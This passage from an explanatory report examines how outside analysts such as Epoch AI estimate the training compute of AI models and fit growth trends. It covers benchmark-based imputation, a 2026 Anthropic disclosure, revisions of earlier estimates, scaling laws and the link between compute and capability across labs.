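It begins with models whose compute and scores are both known, and for each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the scores. The curve is nearly flat where small models fail almost every question, rises steeply in the middle and flattens again near a perfect score. In its simplest form:

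score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₁₀C − b)))

Here b sets the amount of compute at which models reach 50%, and a sets how steep the curve is. Solving for compute gives:

log₁₀C = b + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score))

With the invented values a = 1.5 and b = 25, a score of 50% corresponds to 10^25 FLOP and a score of 80% to 8.4 × 10^25. The method works best in the steep part of the curve, near 50%. Going from 50% to 51% raises the estimate by about 6%, but going from 95% to 96% raises it by over 40%, so a few flawed questions can change the estimate substantially once models have nearly solved a benchmark.

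Epoch AI repeats this for every benchmark on which the model has a score and takes the median of the results. It then considers whatever else it knows about the developer's resources. The biggest difficulty is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a training method yields per operation. A developer with better methods gets the same score from less compute, so a curve fitted to other developers' models will overestimate the compute it used. Epoch AI expected the closed models to be more efficient than the Llama 3 family, so it fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3.

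To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated them from the rest:

| Model left out | Known compute, in FLOP | Estimate from benchmarks | Estimate divided by known value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

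The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that needs no information about the training run. But the test could only use models with known compute, which come mostly from open developers, so it can't show how well the curves fit models from companies that don't publish their methods.

GPT-4.5 allows a rough check on imputing training compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's list gives the model 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently imputed this way. The chip counts and training times in Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's spending imply 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their peak BF16 speed. The geometric mean of that range, 2.6 × 10^26, is about four times the benchmark figure. If the hardware reports are right, imputation can also give estimates that are too low.

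Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1, which do much more computation when answering and so may score higher for the same training compute. It also didn't use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and progress in algorithms would probably have made the estimate too high. Most leading models now reason before they answer, which may be one reason Costa found no figures for closed models from 2026.

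Researchers cannot use imputed figures to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores, because the figures are derived from those scores. In the invented example, a model that scores 80% gets an estimate of 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it exactly on the curve whatever compute it really used. Taking the median of several benchmarks scatters the points a little, but the scores still determine the estimates. Using a benchmark that was left out of the fit only partly solves the problem, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these estimates from such studies, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that they can.

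### Three bands of confidence

Epoch AI gives each figure in its database one of three labels. Each label stands for a 90% confidence interval, so if the labels are accurate, about one true value in ten lies outside its interval. The last column applies each interval to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4.

| Label | Band | What puts an estimate there | Range around 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
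| Confident | Within 3 times | The developer reports the details, or only a minor one such as utilisation is missing | 7.0 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Within 10 times | A further gap, such as an unknown number format | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | Within about 31 times | Little more than plausible ranges for the hardware and training time | 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate. The estimate ranges from about twice GPT-3's compute to more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4 is above or below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A chart that shows only central estimates leaves out this uncertainty.

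The label may understate how reliable the estimate of GPT-4's compute is, though. Epoch AI gives each model a single label for its training compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses a separate set of labels, and there Epoch AI rates the GPT-4 estimate "low-precision", one step better than speculative.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

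On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and an author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Some took considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he acknowledged that disclosing this had a competitive downside but thought the subject too important to keep secret. He drew conclusions from these figures about how well compute tracks AI progress and where legal thresholds should be set.

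The same day, his colleague Jared Kaplan published a chart of how well Anthropic's models predict text after pretraining. OpenAI had released a similar chart in November. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, "Labs rarely share this kind of data." The measure, pretraining loss, leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't convert it directly into FLOP, because both better methods and more compute can lower the loss.

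McCandlish didn't name the models or give a total for any of them. He said "most", so there may be exceptions, most likely among the largest models. He gave an upper limit but no lower one, so a model that used "considerably less" could have used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or 5 × 10^24.

He also didn't set out an accounting method. A user of the online forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), later reported in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit includes post-training and reinforcement learning, and linked to a post from McCandlish's account. IT之家's report doesn't mention this. Including these stages makes the statement stronger, because the total then covers any long reinforcement learning runs.

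McCandlish also didn't say whether he counted the operations that larger models used to write synthetic data, or the earlier training of a base model that Anthropic reused. He didn't mention a number format either. These details don't matter for a model far below 10^26 FLOP, but a different counting rule could put a model just under that limit over it.

The table compares the statement with earlier outside estimates. The first five are Epoch AI's.

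| Model | Estimate, in FLOP | Main basis | Does the statement test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmarks | No, released in 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmarks | No, released in 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Training cost | No, released in 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with other models | No, released in 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models | No, released in 2025 |
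| Claude Opus 4.x | 3 × 10^26, in FP8 (Vladimir Nesov) | Chips and the price of service | Probably, for the 2026 versions |
| Mythos | About 10^27 (Greenblatt) | Anthropic's compute supply | No, could be an exception |

The disclosure therefore neither improves nor worsens Epoch AI's record. Its estimate for Opus 4 is the only one of the five above 10^26, and Epoch AI labelled that estimate speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI doesn't appear to have responded to McCandlish by the following day.

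A newer model doesn't always use more training compute than an older one, so even if later Opus models took less than 10^26 FLOP, Opus 4 may have taken more. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT, which would have put GPT-5 at around 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5.

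OpenAI had published no compute total for either GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI relies on economics to argue that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. New methods for training reasoning models could cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage with competitors close behind, so the company applied them to a smaller model. However, Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

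### How Nesov revised his estimate

The clearest test is of an estimate by Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes compute estimates on LessWrong. He had guessed that Anthropic first trained Opus 4.x, the series of models after Opus 4, with 3 × 10^26 operations in FP8. Replying to backslashN, he accepted that some Opus models were probably below 10^26, most likely versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. He thought the statement was consistent with Mythos, Fable (another of Anthropic's large models) and probably Opus 5.5 having used more.

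If Nesov is right about the Opus models, his guess was at least three times too high as a count of operations. The error could be smaller when measured in chip time, because an H100 is twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, so 3 × 10^26 operations in FP8 take as long as 1.5 × 10^26 in BF16. Nesov called the nature of the disclosed figure indeterminate, because nobody outside Anthropic knows which format it refers to.

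He then worked out which of his assumptions had to change if pretraining had taken a quarter of the compute he expected. By the formula C ≈ 6rN², a model with half the active parameters would do it. But he had inferred the size partly from what Anthropic charges and earns, and a model half as large would cost less to run. To match the same profit margins, Anthropic's chips would have to run at a utilisation of around 0.3 when serving users, where he had assumed 0.6 to 0.7. He preferred to spread the correction over several assumptions:

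| Assumption | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilisation when serving users | 0.6 to 0.7 | About 0.4 |
| Size of training cluster, in H100s | About 50,000 | About 25,000 |
| Tokens, from the rows above | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 6ND, from the rows above | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

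The estimate fell fourfold because it assumed half as many chips, each doing half as many operations per second. The change of format explains the lower speed per chip. Nesov had expected Anthropic to use FP8 because Nvidia designed its Rubin chips to run 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, instead of the usual two times.

The revised numbers are consistent with each other and with McCandlish's limit, but one upper bound can't determine the model's size, the amount of training data and the number format. For example, a model with the original 650 billion active parameters and only 30 training tokens per active parameter would have taken 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits the limit just as well.

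Nesov also inferred from the loss charts that Anthropic and OpenAI probably keep pretraining the same models between releases. If so, Opus 5.0 could be an early version of a new model that had used less compute than Opus 4.8. He suggested that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly with Mythos 5 as a teacher, in which case its own total could leave out much of the compute behind it. Both ideas are guesses, but they show why release dates are a poor guide to which models used more training compute.

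The correction also changed his forecasts. He had expected a leading model of 2027 to start with a pretraining run of 6 × 10^27 operations in FP8. He now expects Anthropic's next large run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in BF16.

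## Growth rates drawn from compute estimates

AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train in 2012. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, according to Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is nearly two billion times as much in 14 years, or average growth of 4.6 times a year. If the newer estimate were ten times too high or too low, the average would still be 3.9 or 5.4 times a year. An error large enough to invalidate a comparison between two models can therefore have little effect on a growth rate measured over many years.

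This average depends entirely on the two models at its ends. Researchers usually fit a line through many models instead, and the result then depends on which models and years they include.

### Fitting the line

Growth by a constant factor makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up means ten times as much compute. Researchers plot each model's estimated compute on such a scale against its release date and fit:

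log₁₀C = a + bt

Here t is the release date in years and b is the slope, in powers of ten per year. The usual method, least squares, chooses the line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points add up to the smallest total. The slope then converts to the two figures that most sources quote:

growth per year = 10^b

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀2 / b ≈ 3.6 / b

A slope of 0.7, for example, means growth of 5 times a year and a doubling time of 5.2 months.

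To estimate the uncertainty in the growth rate, researchers often draw a new sample at random from their list, so that some models appear more than once and others drop out. They refit the line and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the slopes shows how much the result depends on particular models in the list, but not whether the list is representative.

### Revisions since 2018

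OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months equals growth of 11.5 times a year, which OpenAI rounded to ten in its 2018 post. The fit used about 15 models that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate their compute. OpenAI excluded some important results that used modest compute and listed them separately. One was the first Transformer, which took about a twenty-thousandth of the compute OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a model from the same year.

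Epoch AI's first analysis, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), used a much larger sample of 123 milestone models going back to 1952. It found that compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months (95% interval 5.0 to 6.2) from 2010 to early 2022. Fitting only the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017 gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. OpenAI's rate was therefore about right for its own period, but growth slowed afterward.

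Sevilla and colleagues also suggested that very large models had formed a separate trend since late 2015, with training compute doubling only every 9.9 months. They weren't confident in the distinction. They had picked out the large models by eye and then set a statistical threshold to match.

In 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010. It also used a simpler definition of a frontier model, which had to be among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The training compute of these models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% interval of 4.9 to 5.7. The old definition would have given a factor of 3.7 a year on the same data. Using any cutoff from the top five to the top 20 made almost no difference.

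The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated on 5 November 2026), is that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI counts the five largest models at any time as frontier models.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | About 15, large for their time | 2012 to 2017 | 11.5 times | 3.4 |
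| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 98 milestone models | 2010 to 2022 | 4.4 times | 5.6 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 large-scale models | 2015 to 2022 | 2.3 times | 9.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010 to 2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3 times | 5.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to 2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 |
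| Epoch AI, 2026 | Five largest language models | 2020 to 2026 | 5 times | 5.2 |
| Our World in Data, 2026 | Notable models | 2010 to 2026 | 4.3 times | 5.7 |

### What the 2018 rate would have predicted

OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase puts AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, at about 1,740 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Doubling that every 3.4 months gives these predictions:

| Model | Release | Predicted, in FLOP | Calculated or estimated, in FLOP | Prediction too high by |
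|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.4 × 10^25 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 270 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8.6 × 10^28 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4,100 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 4.5 × 10^32 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 480,000 times |

The last prediction is for far more compute than any existing hardware could practically deliver. The largest known AI data centre has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. It would need about 24,000 years to perform that much computation at 40% of its peak BF16 throughput.

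OpenAI warned that past trends can't show how long growth will continue, but thought this trend could last several more years. GPT-3, released two years after the post, took only about twice as much compute as OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero.

Epoch AI's 2024 range of 4 to 5 times a year does better. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's release date, which includes the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25. This is a weak test because GPT-4 was among the models used to fit the rates. GPT-6 Astra is a fairer test because it came out after the rates were fitted. The same extrapolation gives 1.9 to 7.9 × 10^27 FLOP for September 2026, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about half the lower end.

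That shortfall seems to conflict with the newest trend of 5 times a year, since training compute grew by a factor of only 3.6 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. Most of the difference probably arises because GPT-3 was far larger than most of its rivals in 2020. A trend line through the five largest models starts below GPT-3, so it can rise faster.

### How the choice of models changes the rate

A bias in the sample changes the estimated growth rate only if the bias changes over time. If a list leaves out small models equally in every year, the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same.

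The criteria for notable models may have this effect. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI includes any model that cost over $1 million to train, even if it meets no other criterion, such as being highly cited. Hardly any model from the early 2010s could have qualified by cost, so the rule adds mainly large, recent models, which should make the line steeper.

Changes in the mix of models can also make growth look slower over a whole period than in either part of it. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, compute doubled every 3.7 months up to December 2017 and every 4.5 months after that, but every 5.7 months over the whole period. The overall rate is slower because the trend line for the second part starts at about one-twentieth of the level where the first one ends. The later sample presumably contains more models of ordinary size.

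Training compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024, nearly twice the factor for frontier models in general. Epoch AI attributes the difference to language models starting small and catching up with the frontier around 2020. After that, compute for the largest language models grew by a factor of about 5 a year, so projecting the faster rate forward would repeat the mistake of projecting OpenAI's rate.

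Including two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowers the frontier's growth since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year, because they raise the early end of the trend line. Epoch AI's later list of notable models gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of OpenAI's figure, probably because it leaves out the games the system played against itself. With Epoch AI's figure, growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero falls from 300,000-fold to about 1,400-fold, or 4.2 times a year. But on the same list, growth from AlexNet to Google's 2016 translation system GNMT is about 11 times a year.

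Small or hand-picked samples are especially unreliable. In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the median training compute of notable models rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024, but only 1.35-fold the following year. The typical developer can't have changed its plans that abruptly, so most of the jump probably comes from a change in which models were sampled. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line to twelve chosen frontier models and estimates that training compute grows about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, training runs would reach about 10^31.4 FLOP in 2035, while a scenario with tenfold annual growth gives 10^35.5, more than ten thousand times as much.

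### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute grows when developers use more chips, run them for longer or buy faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each of these factors for the ten largest models since 2018. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth multiple divided by the sum of all three logarithms. The share due to more chips, for instance, is log 1.69 divided by that sum.

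| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | About 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | About 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | About 27% |

These rates multiply to 3.6 times a year. Epoch AI measured 4.2 directly, and the product is lower because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. For models with all three figures, the combined growth was 4.3 times a year. Each factor's share of the growth is fairly stable, but among the five largest models, additional chips account for 48%.

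Run length is the hardest of the three factors to keep increasing. If it grew 1.53 times a year, a 100-day run would become an 840-day run in five years, and better chips and methods would arrive long before it finished. Epoch AI expects that growth in training compute could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster. With the other two factors alone, compute would grow about 2.4 times a year.

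Chip supply also limits how fast training runs can grow. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, half the factor for the largest training runs. If both rates continued, the share of the world's new AI chips needed for the largest run would about double each year.

Growth in spending offers a partial check on these rates. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that spending grows 2.6 times a year and operations per dollar 1.35 times, which together imply that compute grows 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI's 2026 figures are 3.5 times for training costs and 1.49 times for chip performance per dollar, which imply compute growth of 5.2 times a year. The two results differ mainly because of the spending figures, which are estimates.

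### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's models broke the pattern of growth in 2025, when GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI attributes the drop to a shift in the balance between pretraining and post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for reasoning models then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining, and far cheaper. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now match the result with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. These amounts are only illustrative, since Epoch AI elsewhere estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final run at about $390 million.

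OpenAI was short of time and of compute for experiments, and it may also have lacked the post-training data to apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI was unsure how much that mattered.

Epoch AI expected the departure to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and any further increase would raise the total substantially. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra supports this prediction. It is about 4.5 times the 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI gives for GPT-4.5, but that is growth of about 2.6 times a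 year, well below the trend.

GPT-5 also shows that the largest models and the best ones can follow different trends. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have meant a 56-fold increase. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform smaller rivals. A trend line fitted to the five largest models can keep rising while developers use their best methods on smaller ones.

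### Uncertain points at the end of the line

An error in one model's compute estimate changes the slope in proportion to the model's distance from the middle of the period. Suppose a line fitted to seven models, one for each year from 2020 to 2026, shows compute growing by a factor of 5 each year. If the 2023 estimate is three times too high, correcting it doesn't change the slope. If only the 2026 estimate is three times too high, correcting it lowers the growth factor to 4.4. If the estimates for 2024, 2025 and 2026 are all three times too high, correcting them lowers it to 4.0.

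The same three errors matter less over a longer period. With one model a year from 2010 to 2026, they would lower the rate only from 5 to 4.7 times a year. But a rate fitted over a long period responds slowly to a real change in growth. For a shorter period, using only notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8. That interval is too wide to show whether growth had sped up or slowed down.

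Recent estimates change by large factors. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the figure low-precision, but its list of notable models gives more than three times as much. Growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5 is 3.1 times a year with the lower figure and 3.9 times a year with the higher one.

Sevilla and colleagues allowed for errors by multiplying each estimate by a random number between one half and two before refitting the trend. This works if the errors are independent, because overestimates and underestimates then largely cancel out. The errors for closed models may well be in the same direction, because outsiders often reason from the same benchmarks, chip prices and earlier models. An estimate that assumes a developer scaled up from its last model also builds part of the trend into the data.

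Many recent models are missing from the fit. About half of the 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, according to Our World in Data, and many of these are the newest leading models. Epoch AI's regression on 428 notable models up to September 2025 includes Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or any Claude 4 model. The fitted line is too shallow if the missing models took more compute than the trend predicts, and too steep if they took less. GPT-5 probably took less, and Anthropic's statement suggests that most of its 2026 models did too.

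## How well compute tracks capability across labs

GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it is the better model. Such cases are consistent with the link between compute and capability, because researchers established that link by comparing models that differed only in scale. Models from rival labs also differ in data, training methods and how long they reason before answering.

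### Scaling laws within one family of models

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data or its compute. As Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, loss follows a power law, which makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For models of a well-chosen size, Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that:

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. The formula gives a loss of 2.11 for 100 petaflop/s-days and 1.88 for 1,000. Every further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by another 11%. Developers can therefore train a few small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one.

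In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind treated size and data separately in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N and D mean the same as in the 6ND rule. The first term is a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two shrink as the model and its dataset grow. The table applies the formula to the sizes of four real models, as if one developer had trained them all on the same kind of data.

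| Sized like | Parameters | Tokens | 6ND, in FLOP | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.05 |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test their scaling law against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla performed better with about the same compute, because Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

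The last row shows the opposite imbalance, called overtraining. A model the size of Qwen3-1.7B has a higher predicted loss than one the size of GPT-3, although training it takes about 17% more compute. Even unlimited data wouldn't bring its predicted loss below 1.99. So ranking two models by compute alone can put them in the wrong order, even when the methods are identical. Developers accept the higher loss because a small model is much cheaper to run.

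Compute and capability have also risen together across the field. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that time horizon and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019. This is weak evidence that compute measures any single model's capability, because any two quantities that grow steadily will correlate. Algorithms also improved over those years. In the paper's model, spending on compute speeds up the search for better algorithms, which makes the effects of compute and algorithms harder to separate.

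### Effective compute

Epoch AI defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. Most people call this algorithmic progress, though Epoch AI thinks the name is a bit misleading, presumably because it leaves out the data. To compare developers with different methods, researchers use effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency relative to a reference method

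Suppose Lab A and Lab B each train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 579,000 petaflop/s-days. Lab A uses the reference method, so its efficiency is 1. Lab B could match Lab A's model with a third of the operations, about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so its efficiency is 3 and its effective compute is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Lab A would need three times as much compute to match Lab B's model.

A threefold efficiency lead equals a little over seven months of progress if the field's efficiency improves sixfold each year, or a full year if it improves threefold.

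Nobody can measure effective compute directly. Outsiders have to infer a lab's efficiency from how capable its models are, so they can't then use effective compute as independent evidence of capability. Using a single multiplier also means assuming that Lab B's advantage is the same for every task and at every scale, which is doubtful.

### Why equal compute gives unequal models

Data may matter more than the design of the model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) collected a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment is small, at about a tenth of a petaflop/s-day per model, and it doesn't cover post-training. But Patel and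 Han varied the data and the recipe separately, whereas most studies have to compare finished models that differ in both.

Three older families of models suggest a similar gap. Gopher matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with roughly a tenth of the compute, according to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online comment. It did so despite being the oldest of the three and using a less efficient balance of model size and training data. Data is a likely explanation, because DeepMind assembled its own text collection for Gopher while the other two developers used a public one. However, a single benchmark can exaggerate such differences if one collection happens to contain more text relevant to that benchmark.

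Distillation makes a student model look efficient because the compute used to train its teacher is usually counted only in the teacher's total. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) excludes distilled models when estimating how fast efficiency improves. Outsiders can't always exclude them, because developers don't have to disclose which models are distilled.

Reinforcement learning can raise scores a lot with little extra compute, at least at first. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 among models that don't reason before answering. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more reasoning text and more compute per answer within the same few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

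Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures and found none in one of them, an index built from the coding test WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, the gain from a given amount of training depends partly on which test a researcher uses.

Training compute excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions. The same model can reason for a few seconds or for hours, and the longer attempt often scores higher. Two models with equal training compute may therefore rank differently only because the tester let one reason for longer.

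### Scores and compute across developers

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares training compute with benchmark performance across many developers, adjusting for release dates. All the major developers get more performance per operation than small developers do. There is also weak evidence that developers who focus on smaller models are more efficient.

Models from the same developer differ widely in how efficiently they turn compute into benchmark performance, so a lab's name is a poor guide to the efficiency of any particular model. After allowing for release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The paper suggests that experiments, specialisation and fine-tuning may be responsible.

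Training compute varies even more. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th. This is why compute can predict scores well in a large sample and still fail to separate two similar models. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 41-fold spread gives these approximate odds for two models from the same developer and period:

| Difference in training compute | Chance that the model with more compute performs better |
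|---|---|
| 3 times | 70% |
| 10 times | 87% |
| 100 times | 99% |

Some of the 41-fold spread probably comes from errors in the compute estimates and noise in the benchmarks, so true efficiency may vary less. But anyone who ranks models by published estimates faces the same errors. The odds of a correct ranking should be somewhat worse for models from different developers, because their average efficiency also differs.

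### How fast efficiency improves

The date of a model matters too, because a FLOP bought less capability in 2023 than it does now. Estimates of the change range widely:

| Source | Models and period | Method | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | Scaling law with efficiency that improves over time | About 3 times (95% interval 1.8 to 5.3) |
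| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Meta's Llama families | Compute needed for equal scores on a common scale | 4 to 8 times |
| Epoch AI | Frontier models | ECI scores combined with compute estimates | About 6 times |
| MIRI | Models from 2023 to 2025 | Cheapest model yet at each level of capability | 16 to 60 times |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, 2019 to 2025 | Retraining small models | About 1.9 times |

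The last figure, a 44-fold gain over six years, assumes that the gains from data and recipes multiply. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. They studied only pretraining, so their estimate excludes any gains from reinforcement learning.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* addresses the problem that benchmarks become too easy within a few years. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark. Epoch AI then split the rise in frontier scores into a part due to more compute and a part due to better software.

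The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For a given level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached or exceeded that level with the least compute so far. The compute figures come from Epoch AI, and the capability scores come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models.

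This estimate depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods. When an inefficient model is the first to reach some level of capability, the next developer to get there can look far more efficient even with ordinary methods. Leaving those two models out would probably bring the result close to the earlier estimates. The higher figure is still relevant to how soon others can match the largest model's capabilities with less compute.

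Comparisons between models of different ages depend on the estimate of yearly efficiency gains. A year after a model is trained with 10^25 FLOP, matching it would take 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if efficiency has tripled, 1.7 × 10^24 if it has risen sixfold, and 1.7 × 10^23 if it has risen 60-fold.

### Gains that grow with scale

All these yearly rates are based on the assumption that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested that assumption by training models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations gave small gains that didn't depend on scale, and their combined gain was less than tenfold.

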